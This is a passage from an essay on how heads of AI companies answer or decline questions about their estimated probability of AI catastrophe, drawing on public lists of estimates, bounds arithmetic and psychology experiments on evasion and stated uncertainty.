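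The table sometimes gives a clearer figure for the interviewer than for the guest. It lists Lex Fridman at 10%, a figure he mentioned while asking Pichai for his, but does not list Pichai. The journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who interviewed Hassabis on *Hard Fork*, have entries of 5% to 15% and 5%, respectively.

PauseAI's list leaves out people who refuse to give a number. In May 2026 it had no entries for Altman or Hassabis, and no category for people who had declined to answer. Of the three laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, only Amodei was listed. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, but it doesn't seem to have left people out for being too optimistic, because the list includes Yann LeCun and the superforecasters. The list ranks people by their figures, alongside risks such as Russian roulette and weekly BASE jumping,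 so an answer like "non-zero" has no obvious place in it.

AI Impacts handles this better by stating the outcome and deadline for each estimate. It lists two estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity won't survive in control of its future if somebody creates something more intelligent than humans this century. A list in this format could also quote a refuser's exact words and leave the number blank.

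### What the missing figures could hide

A blank would at least warn readers not to average the rest. Suppose ten leaders face the question, six state figures that average 30%, and four refuse. If the four privately hold an average of x, the average for all ten is

(6 × 30% + 4 × x) / 10 = 18% + 0.4x

The true average is 20% if the refusers privately put p(doom) at 5%, and 42% if they put it at 60%. Someone who knows nothing about their views can say only that the average is between 18% and 58%. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report such limits before making assumptions that narrow them.

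The published average of 30% is correct only if the four refusers also average 30%, and there is no particular reason to expect that. A leader might keep quiet about a very low p(doom) to avoid looking complacent, or about a very high one to avoid looking reckless. Jacob Coxon's account of executives who are more afraid in private suggests that the missing figures could be high, but he did not name them.

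A median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it can still be misleading when many people refuse to answer. Suppose six of the ten people on a list give figures of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 70%, which have a median of 25%. If the four who refused all privately believe 0%, the median for the ten is 7.5%, and if they all believe 100%, it is 57.5%.

A phrase can narrow the limits if it rules out some values. If one of the four says the risk is "very low", and we take that to mean below 10%, the highest possible average falls from 58% to 49%. An answer of "non-zero" hardly changes the limits.

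Participants in anonymous surveys leave the question unanswered far less often. If 5% of them skipped it and the rest averaged 14.4%, the average for all participants would be between 13.7% and 18.7%. But 85% of the researchers contacted for AI Impacts' 2023 survey did not take part, and if we assumed nothing about them, the average for everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 2% to 87%. The invitation hadn't mentioned risk, so not taking part differs from the refusals of Altman and Hassabis, who knew what question they were declining.

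### What commentators made of the refusals

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Hassabis's answer on *Hard Fork* was the wrong way for Hassabis to handle probabilities in his own head, but plausibly smart public relations, given how people react to any particular p(doom). This praises only Hassabis's tactics, and it fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that Hassabis wasn't being fully genuine. But it also makes the refusal easier to sympathise with, because if any number would provoke a bad reaction, even a leader with a carefully considered estimate might prefer to keep it private.

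In her magazine profile of Altman, Shontell described him as thoughtful and genuine, with long pauses before and during his answers, and contrasted him with chief executives who recite talking points. The pauses are weak evidence that he was sincere when he said he didn't know how to estimate the risk, because people also pause to choose safe words.

Some commentators would presumably prefer that more people refused. By Gold's standard, Altman and Hassabis were right to decline. Gold also recommends a response to Hubinger by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks technologists are irresponsible to spread this kind of fear. Declining to give a number doesn't fully answer this different complaint, because a headline in which an executive "warns" that the odds of extinction are "not zero" can also spread fear.

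*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* criticizes people who trade p(doom) numbers "like baseball cards", but it also challenges people who refuse to give one. It argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. If that is right, a laboratory head who wants to carry on needs to explain why the risk is well below 5%, and answering "non-zero" or "nobody knows" doesn't explain that.

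## What experiments show about how audiences judge evasion

Psychologists have studied how people react to politicians who answer the wrong question, job applicants who leave a question blank and forecasters who admit they are unsure. None of the experiments discussed here tested how people judge an AI leader who refuses to give a p(doom). Some of the results probably carry over, though the lab questions differ from p(doom) in important ways.

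### Answering a different question

In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton tested whether listeners notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In their first study, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked a candidate about either health care or illegal drug use, and in both versions the candidate gave the same answer about universal health care. Participants then had to pick which of four questions the moderator had asked.

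When the moderator's question was about health care, 85% of participants correctly picked its topic. When it was about drugs, only 45% did, and 40% believed it had been about health care. Among people who saw the drugs version, 39% remembered the question if they had no special instructions, compared with 69% if the researchers had told them to watch for dodging. Rogers and Norton think listeners are normally busy deciding whether they like a speaker, which leaves them little attention for judging whether the answer is relevant.

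A dodge can also lower a speaker's ratings if it strays too far from the question. In another study, with 243 people, some heard the candidate respond to a question about the War on Terror with the same remarks about health care. Most of them noticed, and they rated him 2.75 out of 6 on average for qualities such as honesty and likeability. His average was 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question and 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked. Psychologists usually express such gaps in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The paper reports gaps of more than 1, but its averages imply roughly 0.4 and 0.5.

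In an experiment with 275 people, Rogers and Norton found that a candidate who answered the question asked, but with pauses and "um"s, scored lower (2.78) than one who dodged it smoothly (3.24). The long pauses that Alyson Shontell took as a sign of Sam Altman's thoughtfulness might therefore count against him with other audiences.

Saying "I won't give a number" can't work as this kind of dodge, because it openly leaves the question unanswered. Altman's reply to Shontell that a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable is closer, because it is about how much danger people should tolerate, not how much there is. He also questioned the figure, but many listeners may still have thought he had assessed the risk.

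Interviewers can easily help audiences remember a question by keeping its text on the screen during the answer. When Rogers and Norton did this while the candidate spoke in the last of the four studies, with 288 people, the share who remembered the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%.

### Declining outright

Openly declining to answer can leave a worse impression than answering. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) found in seven experiments that people judge someone who withholds information more harshly than someone who admits to something bad.

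Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information* describes the first experiment, in which participants compared two potential dates. Both had filled in a questionnaire about bad behaviour such as stealing and insurance fraud. One had answered all five questions, while the other had ticked "Choose not to answer" for two. Almost 80% of participants preferred the person who had answered everything, even when that person admitted to frequently stealing expensive items.

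*Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016) describes two experiments about job applications. In one, 178 people chose between an applicant whose lowest exam grade was an F and an applicant who declined to say. Although an F is the lowest possible grade, 89% picked the applicant who admitted to one. They thought both applicants had probably failed an exam, but had less trust in the one who hid it. In the other experiment, 103 people imagined that they had smoked marijuana and that a job application asked about drugs. About 70% would have declined to answer, although people playing the employer preferred applicants who said yes. If AI leaders misjudge their audiences in the same way, they may think that refusing to give a p(doom) number is safer than it is.

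Participants also sent significantly less money to partners who had declined to answer personal questions. Each participant received $5 and could send some of it to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return.

The reason for a missing answer made some difference. In a version about good deeds such as giving blood, participants liked people who had some answers missing because of a computer error better than people who had chosen not to answer, but they still preferred people with complete questionnaires. A leader who convinces an audience that he has no p(doom) estimate might therefore reduce the penalty but not avoid it, because people seem to dislike missing information as well as concealment.

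However, audiences don't always assume the worst. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* contrasts the findings about individuals with research suggesting that businesses suffer less for keeping quiet. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied this kind of silence in an experiment published in 2021. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high one.

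In theory, every player with a number above 1 should reveal it. Anyone with a 5 should announce it, so a silent player can have a 4 at most. Anyone with a 4 should then announce that too, and the same reasoning continues down to 1. In practice, some players with low numbers stayed silent, and the guessers overestimated their numbers.

The theory is hard to apply to Altman or Demis Hassabis because listeners would need to know whether the two men want the public to guess too high or too low. A player in the game obviously wants a high guess. The head of an AI company could have commercial reasons to want either, so listeners have no clear reason to raise or lower their guess when he stays silent.

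### Answering a question with a question

*The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2020) reports eight experiments on whether deflection, which means replying with another question, is a better way to avoid an awkward question. When a negotiator asks "Do you have other offers?", an honest answer may cost the speaker money, and a lie may ruin their reputation. Saying "I would rather not answer that question" makes them seem less trustworthy and less likeable.

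The researchers found that deflection can reduce all these drawbacks. In a 2017 poster on four of the experiments, they attribute this to people's sense that they should answer a direct question. Someone who replies with a question breaks this norm but also takes advantage of it. Jokes can also help. Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020) suggests that someone asked about their salary over coffee might reply, "Will that impact who pays for coffee?"

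Altman tried a similar deflection on Capitol Hill when he told a TMZ reporter that anyone with an exact number must be better at statistics than he was. It didn't work very well, since TMZ made his refusal the headline. A negotiator who asks a question often has to keep the conversation pleasant to reach a deal, whereas a reporter can ask again and viewers feel no pressure to answer anything.

A leader could deflect more usefully by asking, "Doom by when, and assuming somebody builds superintelligence?" But if the interviewer answered and the leader still gave no estimate, the audience would probably see the response as an ordinary refusal.

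### Admitting uncertainty

A range would meet Hassabis's worry about false precision, and experiments suggest that ranges do little harm to a speaker's credibility.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, began with 1,122 people, who each read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of people out of work at 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Combined across the three topics, the average ratings out of 7 were:

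| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a statement in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28, but giving a range had no significant effect on either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for words. In an experiment about migration to Britain, people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it responded similarly to the uncertainty. This gives slight reason to hope that the findings apply to p(doom), which also divides people.

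Answering with only a range, such as "between 1% and 30%", may lower trust in the answer. In a mock news article, van der Bles and colleagues told some readers that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, and gave others only the range. The range alone lowered trust in the figures by about a third of a standard deviation, while the range with a best estimate had no significant effect. Neither version significantly changed readers' trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures. A leader might therefore do better to say "my best guess is 5%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%".

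Unemployment figures describe the present, but p(doom) is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this difference by including projections among the COVID-19 statistics it tested. The researchers first tested a current hospitalisation rate on 10,519 people in 12 countries, then current and projected deaths on 2,309 people in Britain. Giving a numerical range made little difference to trust, even for projections, but saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower trust in both the number and its source.

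Forecasters may also worry that people prefer advisers who sound certain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 people made forecasts, mostly about sports games, after receiving advice. They thought less of advisers who began "I am not sure, but", yet did not think less of advisers for giving a range or a probability. According to the economics blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), participants rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" above a flat prediction that the Cubs would win.

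Some participants also chose between two advisers. When the first gave a definite prediction and the second gave an approximate probability, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, only 16.2% did. Expressing uncertainty in words was again more likely to put people off than using numbers, though the wording mattered. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that people were happy with "more likely to win" but disliked advice containing "probably".

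People tolerate uncertain advice, and they also act on it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In a typical study, participants predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some also saw the model's estimate of a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people relied on the advice more when it included such a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. One study covered a grim subject, future American deaths from COVID-19.

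Admitting uncertainty can make a speaker seem more honest but less competent. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66% of participants found a source more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers, and notes that some people may judge such a source less competent. This could explain why participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies judged advisers so poorly for saying "I am not sure" but favorably for giving a probability. Giving a probability suggests that the adviser has examined the uncertainty and knows roughly how large it is.

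### What these results predict for three replies

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk, but not how people react when an AI executive refuses to give a p(doom) number. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it doesn't show whether a number would have made the headlines more believable.

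So any prediction about p(doom) involves some extrapolation, although some need much more of it than others.

| Reply | Prediction | How well the experiments support it |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't give a number" | Listeners notice the refusal | Well supported, since the reply announces it |
| "I won't give a number" | They trust the speaker less than someone who admits to a worrying figure | Supported for personal questions, extrapolated to p(doom) |
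| "Non-zero" | Some listeners think the speaker has answered the question | Extrapolated from studies of dodging |
| "Non-zero" | Listeners trust it less than a range | Extrapolated from vague statements attached to numbers |
| "Somewhere between 1% and 30%" | The speaker loses little or no credibility by being unsure | Supported for statistics and ordinary forecasts, extrapolated to p(doom) |
| "Somewhere between 1% and 30%" | A best guess would make the range more persuasive | Partly supported, by one experiment on unemployment |

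The evidence is weakest for "non-zero". In the experiments on words, readers always had a figure, such as 1,484,000, that the words cast doubt on, but "non-zero" comes without a figure. It also sounds firm, because Hassabis is quite certain that the risk isn't zero, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people like advisers who sound confident. Some listeners might therefore trust him more, even though they may disagree about what "non-zero" means, as they do with other probability phrases.

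The range from 1% to 30% is also far wider than most that researchers have tested. Its top is 30 times its bottom, while the top of the interval in the football example was only twice the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, where the top is about 13 times the bottom, and this range lowered trust in the figures when it appeared without a best estimate. Gaertig and Simmons found that 75% and 95% intervals worked about equally well, but people might still object to a range as wide as 1% to 30%.

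The reason a speaker is unsure may also matter. Rude (2023) proposed that ranges help an expert's credibility when people think an outcome is partly random, as in sport, and help less when they think the expert could have found the answer. P(doom) involves both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can know which discoveries researchers will make, but listeners may suspect that the head of a leading laboratory ought to know whether its systems are controllable.

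### Refusing when nobody knows the answer

An applicant knows their grade, so declining to reveal it can only be a choice to hide it. An AI leader who declines to give a p(doom) may or may not have a figure in mind, and listeners have to judge which is more likely.

Suppose, using invented proportions, that 50 of 100 AI leaders have a private estimate and 50 don't. If 40% of those with an estimate refuse to state it, 20 leaders are hiding a number. If 80% of those without one also refuse and the rest make one up, another 40 refuse because they have nothing to report. Only a third of the 60 refusals are then concealment. A listener who thinks nearly every leader has a private estimate would judge the refusals much less charitably.

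The stated reason should therefore matter more for p(doom) than for exam grades. "I won't give a number" suggests that the speaker has one. Hassabis told Lex Fridman that he has no number because nobody knows enough to work one out, which gives listeners an innocent explanation. This also avoids the weakness of "I am not sure", since he sounds confident that other people don't know either. If he later let slip a private estimate, having given this explanation would probably make the damage worse.

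Researchers could test all this fairly cheaply by filming an actor as the head of an AI company, varying only his answer to the p(doom) question, and showing each version to a different group. One group would hear him refuse without giving a reason, another would hear him refuse on the grounds that nobody knows, and others would hear "non-zero", a range, or a range with a best guess. Participants would rate his honesty and competence separately, and guess what probability he privately believes. Their guesses would show whether people take a refusal to mean that the risk is high, that it is low, or only that he doesn't want to talk about it.
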